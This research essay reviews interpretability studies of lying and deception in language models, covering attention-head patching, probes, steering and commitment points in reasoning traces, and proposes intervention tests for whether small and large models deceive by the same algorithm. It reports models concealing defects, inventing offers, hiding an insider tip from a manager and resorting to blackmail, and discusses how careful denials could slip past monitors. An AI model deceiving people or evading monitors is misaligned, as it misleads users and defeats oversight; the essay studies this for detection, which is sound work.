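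But the choice of tasks favours this result. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could do, and nearly all of their models eventually did them equally well. They warn that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, may show a different pattern. By contrast, a small model that tells crude lies and a large one that tells skilful lies do not perform equally well. The tasks also have short, known correct answers. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on why the model made it, and there may be no single word in the output to measure.

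Shared parts are a particular problem when comparing deceptive models. A model that lies about who received a drink still has to find the names in the prompt and copy one of them, so it may use the same name-mover heads as a model that answers truthfully. Finding those heads in both a small and a large deceptive model would tell us little about how either one selects its answer. The comparison has to target the step where the model selects a false statement over a true one, which none of these tasks involves.

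## What interventions on deceiving language models have found

Several studies have intervened on language models at or near the step where the model selects a false statement. They usually find a small part of the model where a change makes the output more truthful. A change can have that effect for many reasons, so finding such a part does not by itself identify the algorithm that produces the lies.

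### Forty-six attention heads in Llama 2

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model whether simple statements were true or false. It got more than 95% right with honest prompts, and often less than 5% right with the prompts that best induced lying. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the wrong answers, because the dataset included only statements that the 7-billion-parameter version judged correctly and confidently. Random guessing would also get about half of them right, so a model that is nearly always wrong must have some information about the right answer.

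Campbell and colleagues call this dishonesty, but it isn't clearly deception, because the model was following an instruction and nothing depended on whether the user believed the answer.

They then moved the outputs of attention heads from an honest run into a lying run. Moving all the heads in layers 19 to 23, over the last 25 tokens, raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To see which heads mattered, they left out one head at a time on 50 statements about science. Only 46 heads mattered, or 0.9% of the heads in the model. Moving those 46 alone raised accuracy on the full set of science statements to 83%.

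The same heads worked with other prompts and topics, but unevenly. With one other lying prompt, accuracy was at least 89% on all six topics. With the prompt used to choose the heads, it was only 40% on statements about inventions, compared with 81% in the honest run.

The reverse swap, which moves the heads from a lying run into an honest one, should make the model lie if the heads hold the decision to lie. For statements about companies, this worked with the original lying prompt, lowering accuracy from 98% to 9%. With an instruction to answer "in a deceptive manner", accuracy stayed at 95%, although the honest-to-lying swap had restored it to 98%. Under that prompt, swapping the heads could stop the lying but not cause it, so something else in the model must contribute to it.

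### What the swap leaves open

A simple high-level model of this task has three variables: whether the statement is true, whether to lie, and which answer to give. The answer matches the truth unless the language model is to lie, in which case it is the opposite. Some probing results fit this high-level model. Campbell and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in honest runs, and many of these probes also worked in lying runs up to about layer 23, with accuracy as high as 90%. In later layers, the accuracy of many probes fell far below chance, to as little as 10%, as if the language model had reversed its representation of whether the statement was true.

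But the 46 heads could carry more than one of these variables. Suppose that in the base run the model is told to lie about a true statement, so it answers "False". The table shows the answer each possibility predicts after a swap from an honest run.

| What the heads carry | Source has the same statement | Source has a different, false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to lie | True | True |
| Which answer to give | True | False |
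| Whether the statement is true | False | True |

Campbell and colleagues tested the swap only on the same statement under two instructions. Its success counts against the last row but doesn't distinguish between the other two rows. They acknowledge that the reversal they saw could be a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit or something to do with the answer words.

Identifying the algorithm would require stating a model like this in advance and checking its predictions with many different sources. No published study appears to have done this for lying or deception in any language model. The studies below give evidence about where or when an intervention works, or about which inputs matter.

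### Lying in larger and smaller models

Campbell and colleagues found that their lying prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Scoring may be part of the reason. According to the blog post *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, the 7-billion-parameter model tends to write something like "wink wink" before its false answer. A scorer that looks only at the first few tokens then counts the response as neither true nor false.

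That post and *Interpretability of LLM Deception* come closest to tracing lying across model sizes. The latter covers 20 chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and finds the same three stages across families and sizes. The post describes these stages in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as follows.

1. Around layer 8, the activations under honest and lying instructions separate into two clusters.
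2. Around layer 13, true and false statements separate within each cluster.
3. Over the next few layers, the arrangement of true and false statements under the lying instruction turns round until it is the opposite of the honest one.

For each instruction, the post draws an arrow from the average activation for true statements to the average for false ones. It measures the turn as the difference in direction between the two arrows. In Qwen 1.8B, which never lied, the arrows stayed almost parallel all the way to the last layer. Qwen 14B lied most of the time, and its arrows turned only part of the way. The post used only one wording of the lying instruction, so Qwen 1.8B might have lied with a different wording.

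The turn almost follows from the behaviour, even though it looks like a mechanism that develops with size. The last layers have to separate "True" from "False" as outputs. If a model calls true statements false and false ones true, its late activations will be arranged the opposite way from those of an honest run, whatever algorithm produced the reversal. A model that never lies won't show the turn. The angle between the arrows therefore predicts lying well, but two models with the same angle may run very different algorithms.

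*Interpretability of LLM Deception* also reports interventions showing that, in every model tested, only a few layers and heads caused lying, all of them in the third stage. Steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations as the model runs, reduced lying effectively only in those layers. This is causal evidence from many models about where lying is produced, but it doesn't show whether they use the same algorithm. Two models could lie using the same layers even if one reverses its answers whenever the prompt contains a word like "lying" and the other does so whenever it infers that the user wants a wrong answer.

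Other comparisons use only probes. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues used activations to predict the answers that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B give under deceptive instructions. *Caught in the Act* reports probes that detect deceptive arguments no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but with 70–80% accuracy in models with more than 7 billion. This difference doesn't establish that the small and large models run different algorithms, because a probe can fail on a small model either when the information is missing or when it is stored in a form the probe can't read.

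### The sentence where a model commits to deceiving

The models in these experiments had nothing to gain from lying, but in *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five settings in which a model could gain by misleading someone.

| Setting | The model's goal | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Get rid of all its cards | Playing a card that doesn't match the rank it claims |
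| Maze guide | Earn more by keeping an explorer in the maze | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment advice | Earn commission | Recommending the product with the highest commission and the worst prospects |
| Used-car sale | Sell at the current price | Concealing a known defect |
| Job negotiation | Maximise pay | Claiming a better offer that doesn't exist |

The labels follow from fixed rules, so nobody has to judge whether a response is deceptive. But the rules don't take into account why the model acted as it did. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that poor advice in the maze may be labeled as deceit. The guide's prompt lists the shortest moves, so bad directions are unlikely to come from ignorance, but they could come from carelessness. Merrill and Srivastava also say that no prompt asks for deception. This is questionable for the maze, since only bad directions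 can keep the explorer there longer.

They studied four models that write out their reasoning before acting: the R1-Distill versions of Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion), and GPT-OSS-20B. They used resampling to find the point at which a model commits to deceiving.

1. Run the model repeatedly from the same situation until it has given both an honest and a deceptive response.
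2. Cut one response off after a certain sentence of its reasoning, and generate 50 new continuations from there. The share that end in deception is the deception rate at that sentence.
3. Repeat this at other sentences, concentrating on the stretch where the rate changes most.
4. Mark a commitment point wherever a single sentence raises the rate by more than 30 percentage points.

For example, if 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 35 of 50 after it, the rate has risen from 20% to 70%, and the sentence is a commitment point. When human readers saw the reasoning up to just before the marked sentence, a majority predicted deception in 26% of examples. When they also saw the sentence, this rose to 79%.

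Many deceptive responses contain no commitment point. One appears in 58% of deceptive responses from Qwen-7B, 41% from Llama-8B, 26% from Qwen-14B and 16% from GPT-OSS-20B. The two Qwen models differ most in the job negotiation, where 58% of Qwen-7B's deceptive responses have a commitment point but only 2% of Qwen-14B's do. In the same negotiation, a single sentence sharply lowers the deception rate in 64% of Qwen-14B's honest responses, compared with 32% of Qwen-7B's. Qwen-14B may already be likely to make the false claim when it starts a response and sometimes become less likely to later, while Qwen-7B more often becomes likely to make it partway through.

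That would be an interesting difference between a small and a large deceiver, but not necessarily a difference in algorithm. Both models could have the same parts with different strengths, as with the influence of examples and word meanings in Qwen3.

### Patching the commitment sentence

Merrill and Srivastava next looked for attention heads that support the deceptive sentence at a commitment point. They replaced the heads' activations during that sentence with activations from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. In each model, they ranked the heads by an estimate of their effect and doubled the number of heads replaced until the sentence's probability fell by at least half in a validation set from the card game. They then tested the chosen heads on new card games and, without further adjustment, in the other settings.

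The measure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Halving it makes a ten-token sentence about a thousand times less likely, so even moderate disturbances compound across tokens. To see how much of the effect came from disturbance alone, the researchers also inserted activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated responses.

| Model | Heads | Honest activations, card game | Unrelated deceptive, card game | Honest activations, other settings | Unrelated deceptive, other settings |
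|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6% | 32.5% | 52.8% | 18.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2% | 34.3% | 48.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5% | 34.2% | 30.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4% | 67.1% | 77.3% | 69.1% |

Patching the chosen heads reduced the probability more than patching the same number of random heads, which reduced it by 3% to 14% in the three smaller models and by about 28% in GPT-OSS-20B. The chosen heads still had an effect in very different settings, even though they were selected using a card game.

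It is less certain that these heads carry anything specific to honesty. Merrill and Srivastava describe the transfer to new settings as strongest in GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model, but activations from unrelated lies had nearly as large an effect in that model. The gap was only eight percentage points, compared with 34 in Qwen-7B. Another control pushed the heads in the average direction of deception, which shouldn't make a deceptive sentence less likely, but in GPT-OSS-20B it reduced the sentence's probability by 51% in the new settings. Most of the effect in GPT-OSS-20B therefore seems to come from disturbing heads that the sentence depends on.

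The control with unrelated lies may understate the effect of honesty, because inserting activations from a different context is disruptive in itself. A better control would insert activations from a differently worded lie that continues the same reasoning. Without it, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from making the model more honest and how much from changing its wording.

Making one sentence less likely also leaves the model able to tell a different lie. Merrill and Srivastava checked this in Qwen-7B by steering the chosen heads towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after a high-risk point, then letting the model continue. Deception fell in all five settings, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They expected a modest effect because the steering was brief, but the drop was much smaller than the patching results might suggest.

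The researchers found the heads separately in each model and never tested them across models, not even between the two Qwen models. The reductions in the card game were similar, 57.6% and 53.2%, because the researchers chose both sets of heads to reach a reduction of about half, so the similarity is not evidence of a shared mechanism. There is also no simple way to reuse one model's heads in the other, since the smaller model has 784 heads and the larger has 1,920. A test across models would have to exchange activations through trained maps, as in the test on toxic models, or test both models against the same high-level model.

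### When a false answer counts as deception

A false statement can be useful without being false *because* it is useful. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) points out that many studies don't even separate lying from hallucination, in which a model is simply wrong. Shkolnikov, who proposed the coin-flipping trader example, distinguishes four things researchers may wrongly infer from deceptive-looking output. He tested each in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

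Language models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, the transcript and activations are the same in every run, so no run can contain a secret choice that differs from the others. When later asked what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the prompt had stated a secret choice, they assigned it about 99.9% of their answer probability. A model that gives different answers about its secret choice may therefore never have made one.

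A language model can give a false answer even when it rates the true one as more likely, because it usually picks each token partly at random. In questions about an equipment log, the sampling settings allowed a false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. About one in five answers sampled in those cases was false, including some where the model preferred the true answer. Merrill and Srivastava's method is less affected by this randomness because it estimates a rate from 50 continuations.

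Even a real preference for the false answer may have nothing to do with misleading anyone. To test this, Shkolnikov used a story in which a trading system called Alpha receives a confidential tip, trades on it and then has to answer a question from its manager, Amy. In one version, Amy knows only what Alpha reports. In the other, she already knows about the tip, so a denial can't mislead her. He measured the preference for concealment as

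$$q = \frac{P(\text{deceptive answer})}{P(\text{deceptive answer}) + P(\text{truthful answer})}$$

When no money depended on the answer, Amy's ignorance of the tip raised the preference for a false answer by 33 percentage points in Gemma and by 13 in Qwen. So what the listener knows can affect this preference.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the question. When "Yes" was the truthful answer, it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When "No" was truthful, it was 8 points and 1 point. One possible explanation is that telling the model about Amy's knowledge makes "Yes" more likely whatever the question. If $a$ is the effect of her knowledge and $b$ is this shift towards "Yes", and the two simply add up, then for Gemma

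$$a + b = 59, \qquad a - b = 8$$

which gives $a = 33.5$ and $b = 25.5$. For Qwen, $a$ is 13 and $b$ is 12. On this reading the average is a fair estimate of the effect of Amy's knowledge, but the shift towards "Yes" is nearly as large.

Another explanation applies to both kinds of question. The sentence that makes Amy aware repeats the fact that Alpha might conceal, which is that someone told Alpha about the merger before it was public. This repetition could make the truthful answer more likely even if Amy's beliefs play no part in the model's computation. A follow-up experiment with different wording for Amy's knowledge didn't settle whether her beliefs explained the effect.

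These experiments changed the prompt rather than the activations. They support including a path from the listener's knowledge to the answer in any high-level model of these networks, but they don't show what lies along that path. It could be a variable for what Amy believes or a response to certain phrases.

Changes to the prompt can still provide evidence against an algorithm. If Alpha's stated aim of maximising returns drove its answers, adding that aim should increase concealment when concealment protects the profit and reduce it when concealment forfeits the profit. Adding the aim increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profit, but also by 3 points when it forfeited the profit. Qwen's increases were 9 and 4 points. The increases when concealment forfeited the profit count against a simple profit-seeking model, though only tentatively, because checks suggested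 that the networks did not reliably track which answer would cost money.

The last mistaken inference is about where a deceptive strategy comes from. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave Alpha a motive for concealment with one that also told it how to conceal the tip. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A model that conceals something under the second prompt may be using the tactic it was given, but under the first it has to get one from somewhere else, possibly its training data.

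### Instructed and spontaneous deception

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception, which Campbell and colleagues studied, with deception in response to an incentive, which Merrill and Srivastava studied. It tested a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt stated a fact and then asked about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up (fabrication) or to leave something out (omission). Others only gave it an incentive to deceive. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores matched a human rater's for 85% of fabrications and 82% of omissions.

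For each kind of deception, Luikham computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for honest answers from those for deceptive ones. In layer 35, over the answer tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Chance would give about 0.01, so instructed and spontaneous deception overlap, but only partly.

Luikham then steered the model away from deception along each direction. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and more deceptive answers score higher.

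| Prompts | No steering | Away from instructed direction | Away from spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |

Each direction reduced both kinds of deception, and the instructed direction usually worked better. But probes transferred better when trained on spontaneous deception. They detected instructed deception with 98% accuracy, compared with 89% for probes trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception.

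Because spontaneous fabrication was so rare, Luikham also separately analyzed the prompts where it occurred. Steering away from the instructed direction made 97% of those answers honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random directions. A study without the random-direction control could therefore easily overestimate the effect of steering away from a deception direction.

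The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. But a probe at that token detected spontaneous deception with only 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while a probe on the answer reached 93%. A researcher who used a probe to look for the variable would therefore dismiss the location that gives the most control.

The directions from that token also show why controlling a model's behavior doesn't identify the variable behind it. In layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, yet steering along either one reduced both kinds of deception. The steering took place in layers 19 to 32, where the angle may be different. If the directions are nearly perpendicular there too, two almost unrelated changes have the same effect, so we can't infer from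 that effect which of them, if either, matches the quantity that normally determines whether the model deceives.

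## Designing the test for a small and a large deceiver

Testing whether a small and a large language model deceive by the same algorithm requires at least two candidate algorithms and interventions that would make those algorithms produce different outputs.

### Two candidate algorithms

For example, both networks could play a car dealer's assistant who can see each car's records. When a buyer asks whether a car has been in an accident, both networks sometimes answer "no" even though its records list one.

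In H1, a cue in the prompt triggers the denial. Let $T$ be 1 if the item has the fault that the buyer asks about, and let $C$ be 1 if the prompt contains the word "commission". The statement $S$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Then

$$\text{H1:}\quad S = T\,(1 - C)$$

A network that runs H1 tells the truth unless the word appears, and then it always says "no".

In H2, the network lies because of what the lie would achieve. Let $K$ be 1 if the listener already knows about the fault, and let $G$ be 1 if hiding a fault would pay. The decision to mislead, $D$, is 1 only if there is a fault, the listener doesn't know about it and hiding it would pay:

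$$\text{H2:}\quad D = T\,(1 - K)\,G, \qquad S = T\,(1 - D)$$

These variables roughly follow the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), under which one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the claim, and the deceiver does not itself believe the claim. That definition refers only to behaviour, but H2 also requires the network to compute its answer from these variables. $T$ has to be what the network treats as true, because an assistant that misread the records would be mistaken rather than deceptive. The test should therefore use only facts that each network reports correctly when it has no incentive to lie.

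There is some evidence that researchers could find $K$. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave language models stories in which two characters each fill a container, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. In one experiment, a sentence in the story said that this character couldn't see what the other was doing, so the right answer was "unknown". When the researchers replaced the activations for that sentence with those from a story in which the character could see, the answer changed to the actual contents of the container. In Llama-3-70B, this worked in layers 10 to 23.

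These stories involved no deception, and the experiments used only examples that the network answered correctly. The question was also directly about a belief. A deceptive assistant would have to use the buyer's knowledge even when it isn't mentioned in the question.

### Interventions on which they disagree

In the base input, the car has had an accident, the buyer doesn't know, there is an incentive to hide the accident, and the prompt mentions a commission. H1 and H2 both predict "no". The source inputs come from a different scenario, in which an estate agent's assistant is asked whether a roof has ever leaked. The roof is sound in every source input, so H1 and H2 also predict "no" for these.

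H1 has no variables for the buyer's knowledge, the gain or a decision, and H2 has no variable for the cue. A network could store this information without using it, so we add the missing variables to each candidate but have them affect nothing. The table shows the assistant's answer about the car after each swap.

| Variable imported | Source | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$: the listener knows | The buyer has read the survey | no | yes |
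| $G$: hiding a fault wouldn't pay | The agent earns a fixed commission | no | yes |
| $C$: no cue | The agent earns a "bonus" for a high price | yes | no |
| $D$: no decision to mislead | The same as the car, except that there is no fault | no | yes |
| $K$: the listener doesn't know | The buyer hasn't read the survey | no | no |

Importing "the listener already knows" makes the assistant admit the accident under H2, because $D$ becomes 0, but changes nothing under H1. A swap that only copied the source's answer would leave the answer at "no", so it couldn't be mistaken for success. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the sentence that made Amy aware of the tip also repeated the fact the network might be concealing. The change of scenario removes this problem, because a roof survey contains nothing about a car accident.

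The bottom row is a control. If importing a state in which the buyer *doesn't* know also produced a "yes", the swap would probably be disrupting the lie rather than changing what the network computes about the buyer.

The source for $D$ in the table keeps the cue and the motive but gives the network nothing to hide. If we instead took an honest state from a prompt without the word "commission", the swap would remove the cue, so the lie would end under H1 as well. Any network that lies only sometimes has some internal difference between lying and not lying, and we learn little about what controls that difference by swapping it.

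All of these swaps test whether a lie can be stopped. Starting a lie is a separate test, which the 46 heads in Llama 2 failed under one of the prompts. Suppose that the car has had an accident and the buyer doesn't know, but hiding it would bring no gain and there is no cue. In the source scenario, a roof has leaked, the buyer has read the survey, and the agent earns a bonus. Both candidates predict a truthful "yes" in each scenario. If we copy $G$ from the roof scenario into the car scenario, H2 predicts a lie and H1 still predicts the truth.

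A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The answer would also stay at "no" if we had swapped irrelevant activations, so we should first use a probe to check that the activations we swap carry the buyer's knowledge. Even if they do, the network may keep the same information in a second place. In layers 24 to 31 of Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues got no clear effect from swapping the visibility sentence alone or the later words alone, but swapping both changed the answer. They think the network looks up the information by matching two copies of a reference, so changing only one copy breaks the match. A researcher who tried only one location could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use what the buyer knows.

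### What the results would mean

If both networks fit H2, they run the same algorithm at that level of description. Both would then lie because the buyer doesn't know about the fault and hiding it would be profitable, even if the larger network is better at judging when those two conditions hold.

If the small network fits H1 and the large one fits H2, they run different algorithms, and removing the word "commission" would make the small network honest but not the large one. Showing that the algorithms differ requires positive evidence for H1 in the small network, such as a successful swap of the cue, because a failure to find H2 there could just mean that the search was poor.

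The large network might also fit H3, a more detailed version of H2. Suppose H3 adds a variable $E$ for whether the buyer can check the answer. When the network decides to mislead, it says "No" if the buyer can't check and "Not that I'm aware of" if the buyer can. If we drop $E$ and treat both replies as denials, H3 becomes H2. A small network that always says "No" when it decides to mislead could then share H2 with the large network but not H3.

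This works only because $E$ affects the wording and not the decision. If the large network told the truth whenever the buyer could check, H2 would predict lies that the network doesn't tell, so H2 would no longer be a coarse version of the network's algorithm.

If neither network fits any of the three, the test doesn't settle whether they deceive in the same way.

### Networks that behave differently

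A small and a large network will often answer the same question differently. They then don't meet the definition of exact sameness, even before we swap anything, because the definition counts choosing an input as an intervention. We can restrict the test to inputs on which the networks agree, or treat outputs as the same when they differ only in ways we don't care about.

We can still distinguish H1 from H2 after restricting the inputs, because the two candidates give the same answer to every unaltered scenario above and disagree only after a swap. However, the verdict would cover fewer situations. We would have to leave out scenarios where the prompt mentions a commission and the buyer knows about the accident, because a network running H1 lies pointlessly in them and one running H2 doesn't. We should therefore report how many scenarios remain and what they have in common.

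Grouping outputs deals with differences in style, so a blunt "no" and a polished paragraph can count as the same statement if a buyer would draw the same conclusion from both. Researchers should fix the groups before looking at any swaps, because broad enough groups would make any two networks match.

A single network may also use several algorithms. It might follow a cue on questions about money and consider the buyer's knowledge on questions about safety. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) proposes a way to handle this.

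1. Choose a minimum IIA.
2. For each high-level model, look for the largest set of inputs on which it reaches that minimum.
3. Assign the largest of these sets to its high-level model, then repeat with the remaining inputs.
4. Assign any inputs left over to a trivial model with no real internal structure.

One experiment used a version of GPT-2 Small trained to evaluate short logical expressions. Individual high-level models perfectly fitted at most half of the 64 inputs, but one combination of two models fitted 75% and another 88%. When the required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was only 80%, every candidate covered every input. A lenient threshold can therefore make rival algorithms look equally good.

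The procedure selects inputs on which a model does well, so the way it divides the inputs may partly reflect luck. For the two deceivers, stating the division as a rule, such as "H1 for questions about money", and testing it on new scenarios would be more convincing. The two networks could use the same two algorithms but follow different rules for when to use each.

### Which algorithm counts as deception

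There is no agreed algorithm for deception, so H2 is only one proposal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard philosophical view that deceiving means intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. This definition excludes honest mistakes, jokes and role play, but it includes misleading by omission, which H2 would miss because its only outputs are "yes" and "no". The paper also notes that it is highly controversial whether language models have beliefs and intentions in the required sense. Testing for H2 avoids that question because it only checks whether certain internal states have certain effects.

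The network is playing the role of a car dealer, so the gain in $G$ could belong to the dealer or to the network. In an exploratory experiment, Shkolnikov told the networks that Alpha's profits were fictional and that their own performance had a separate score. The network's own score changed its preference for concealment by about 6 percentage points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 points for Alpha's profits. The two stakes weren't directly comparable, and the networks didn't track Alpha's profits reliably. Still, a version of H2 with both kinds of gain would be worth testing, because a network that chooses its lies for what they achieve could fail a version with only one.

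### Bad execution or a different algorithm

Suppose the prompt mentions a commission and the buyer says they have read the accident report, and the small network denies the accident anyway. H1 predicts this lie. But the network might also be running H2 and have wrongly set $K$ to 0 because it failed to register what the buyer knows.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry the information, the system must use it, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. If the state for $K$ is wrong and the later steps respond as if the buyer were ignorant, it is natural to say that the network runs H2 on a mistaken value.

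Two swaps on the failures can test this. In the first, we replace the state for $K$ in the clumsy lie with the state from a scenario where the network correctly took account of what the listener knew. The lie should stop if the network had misread the buyer, but continue under H1. In the second, we move the state for $K$ from the clumsy lie into a scenario where the network admits a fault because the buyer already knows. If that state represents "the buyer doesn't know", the network should start lying, even though the text the state came from says the buyer does know.

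We should require both results. If we could call any failure a misreading after the fact, no lie would count against H2.

A third possibility is that the network represents the buyer's knowledge correctly but doesn't use it to produce its answer. Neither swap would then change anything, just as under H1. We would have to check whether $K$ affects the answer in other scenarios. If it never does, the network isn't running H2, even though it represents what the buyer knows.

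The alignment map for $K$ also has to capture the network's mistakes. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, trained maps on four-option science questions, which Gemma-2-2B answered correctly about 80% of the time. They trained one map to reproduce the network's own answer probabilities after a swap, and another to produce the correct answers. They then swapped in states from questions the network had got wrong. The network repeated the source's wrong choice 86% of the time with the first map and 72% with the second.

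The benchmark's score rewards correct answers, and the map trained on correct answers scored slightly higher, 71.5% to 70.0%. A researcher who chose a map by that score would pick the worse one for studying failures. To study clumsy lies, it makes sense to train the map on what the network does rather than on what it would do if it followed H2.

### Reasoning written out as text

Many large models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the variables in H2 may be spread over hundreds of words. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. Anything the person needs after a reset must be on the board. Similarly, a language model can use the text so far to recompute everything it carries from one step to the next.

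The network may not use the words in their usual sense. Levy and colleagues describe a procedure that adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back, so its notes look wrong even though its answer is right. A sentence such as "I should be open with this buyer" therefore isn't enough to show that $D$ is 0.

The reasoning may not contribute to the decision. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) distinguishes systems that reason and then decide from systems that decide and then write an explanation. Even a model that writes its reasoning first may already have decided. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. Steering the activations that carried this decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending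 on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the change. By contrast, *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a model whose decision to intervene became easy to read only near the end of its reasoning.

A probe may also decode an option the model is still considering rather than its final decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) applied a probe to a model's activations just before the model first mentioned an option it later rejected. The probe recovered that option 79% of the time and the final answer 30% of the time. One of the experiment's controls failed, so these figures are only suggestive, but they are a good reason to test $D$ with swaps as well.

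In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show how to swap text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and chose cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more text they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Similarly, the buyer's knowledge could influence many sentences of a large network's reasoning without appearing in any of them, so a test of $K$ may have to move a long passage.

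The source of the inserted text also matters. In a scenario where models resorted to blackmail, sentences that researchers had written to discourage it had almost no effect, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating the blackmail. So if we inserted "the buyer already knows" by hand and the lie continued, this would be weak evidence against H2. The passage must also stop before the reasoning reveals the answer. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, about 87% of the reasoning passages had already stated the answer when he measured the preference for concealment, so he repeated the measurement on shortened passages.

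A decision reached in text and one reached in activations can count as the same under the definition. We treat the generated words as low-level variables alongside the activations, and let $D$ correspond to a passage in the large network and to a few directions in the small one. If swapping the passage and swapping the directions both have the effect H2 predicts, both networks implement H2. But judging whether a passage contains a decision is not a linear operation, so a rule that permits only rotations doesn't cover it. Researchers would need a separate rule for text, such as allowing only whole passages that the same network wrote. A finer model with a variable for the written plan would still distinguish the networks.

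### Controls

Wider layers already give the large network more chances to match H2 by accident, and a more flexible alignment map could produce a false match. Before the experiment, researchers should therefore fix the class of maps, the number of dimensions for each variable, the number of locations to search and the number of training pairs, using the same limits for both networks. The final test should use a new kind of scenario, such as a job negotiation.

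Several controls would show whether these limits are strict enough.

| Control | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Untrained networks of both sizes | Neither H1 nor H2 fits |
| Copies of both networks trained to disclose every fault | Importing the cue, the gain or the buyer's ignorance doesn't start a lie |
| Networks of both sizes trained to run H1 or H2 | The test identifies the right algorithm |
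| Random directions in the original networks | The real map scores much higher |

The honest copies are probably the most informative. They may still represent what the buyer knows and what a lie would gain, but their answers don't depend on either. If the search still found H2 in the large honest copy, the deceptive computation would be coming from the map rather than the network. The networks with known algorithms show whether the test is too weak to detect H2 when it is present. But they are easier cases than natural networks, because their training would make the variables easy to find.

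The test needs the random directions because chance scores vary between variables, as they did in Alpaca. In Llama-3.1-8B, Muratore and Mathis found that random directions averaged 33% IIA for the position of the correct option but only 16% for the answer itself.

### Whether a coarse match is enough

Suppose both networks pass as H2 but only the large one fits H3. One view is that a match at H2 is all we should ask for. Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms exist at many levels, none of which is uniquely correct, and that the best level depends on what researchers want to do. If they want to know what triggers deception, H2 is a sensible level. If they found that the small network stops lying once the buyer knows about the accident, they would have good reason to expect the same of the large one.

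This holds only where the two networks reach the same conclusion about the buyer. The large network might infer that a buyer who is a mechanic will notice the repairs, while the small one might conclude this only if the conversation says so explicitly. Both would then follow H2, but one could lie and the other tell the truth in the same conversation.

Relying on a coarse match is harder to justify when the aim is to monitor the large network. H2 doesn't specify where either network stores its decision, so a probe built for the small network doesn't show where to look in the large one. H2 also leaves out how well the network hides the deception, because we treated "No" and "Not that I'm aware of" as the same statement. A monitor that learned to catch flat denials in the small network could miss more careful denials in the large one.

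Further training could also affect the two networks differently. If developers penalised flat denials, the small network might stop lying, because it has no other way to lie. The large one could switch to "Not that I'm aware of" and keep following H2.
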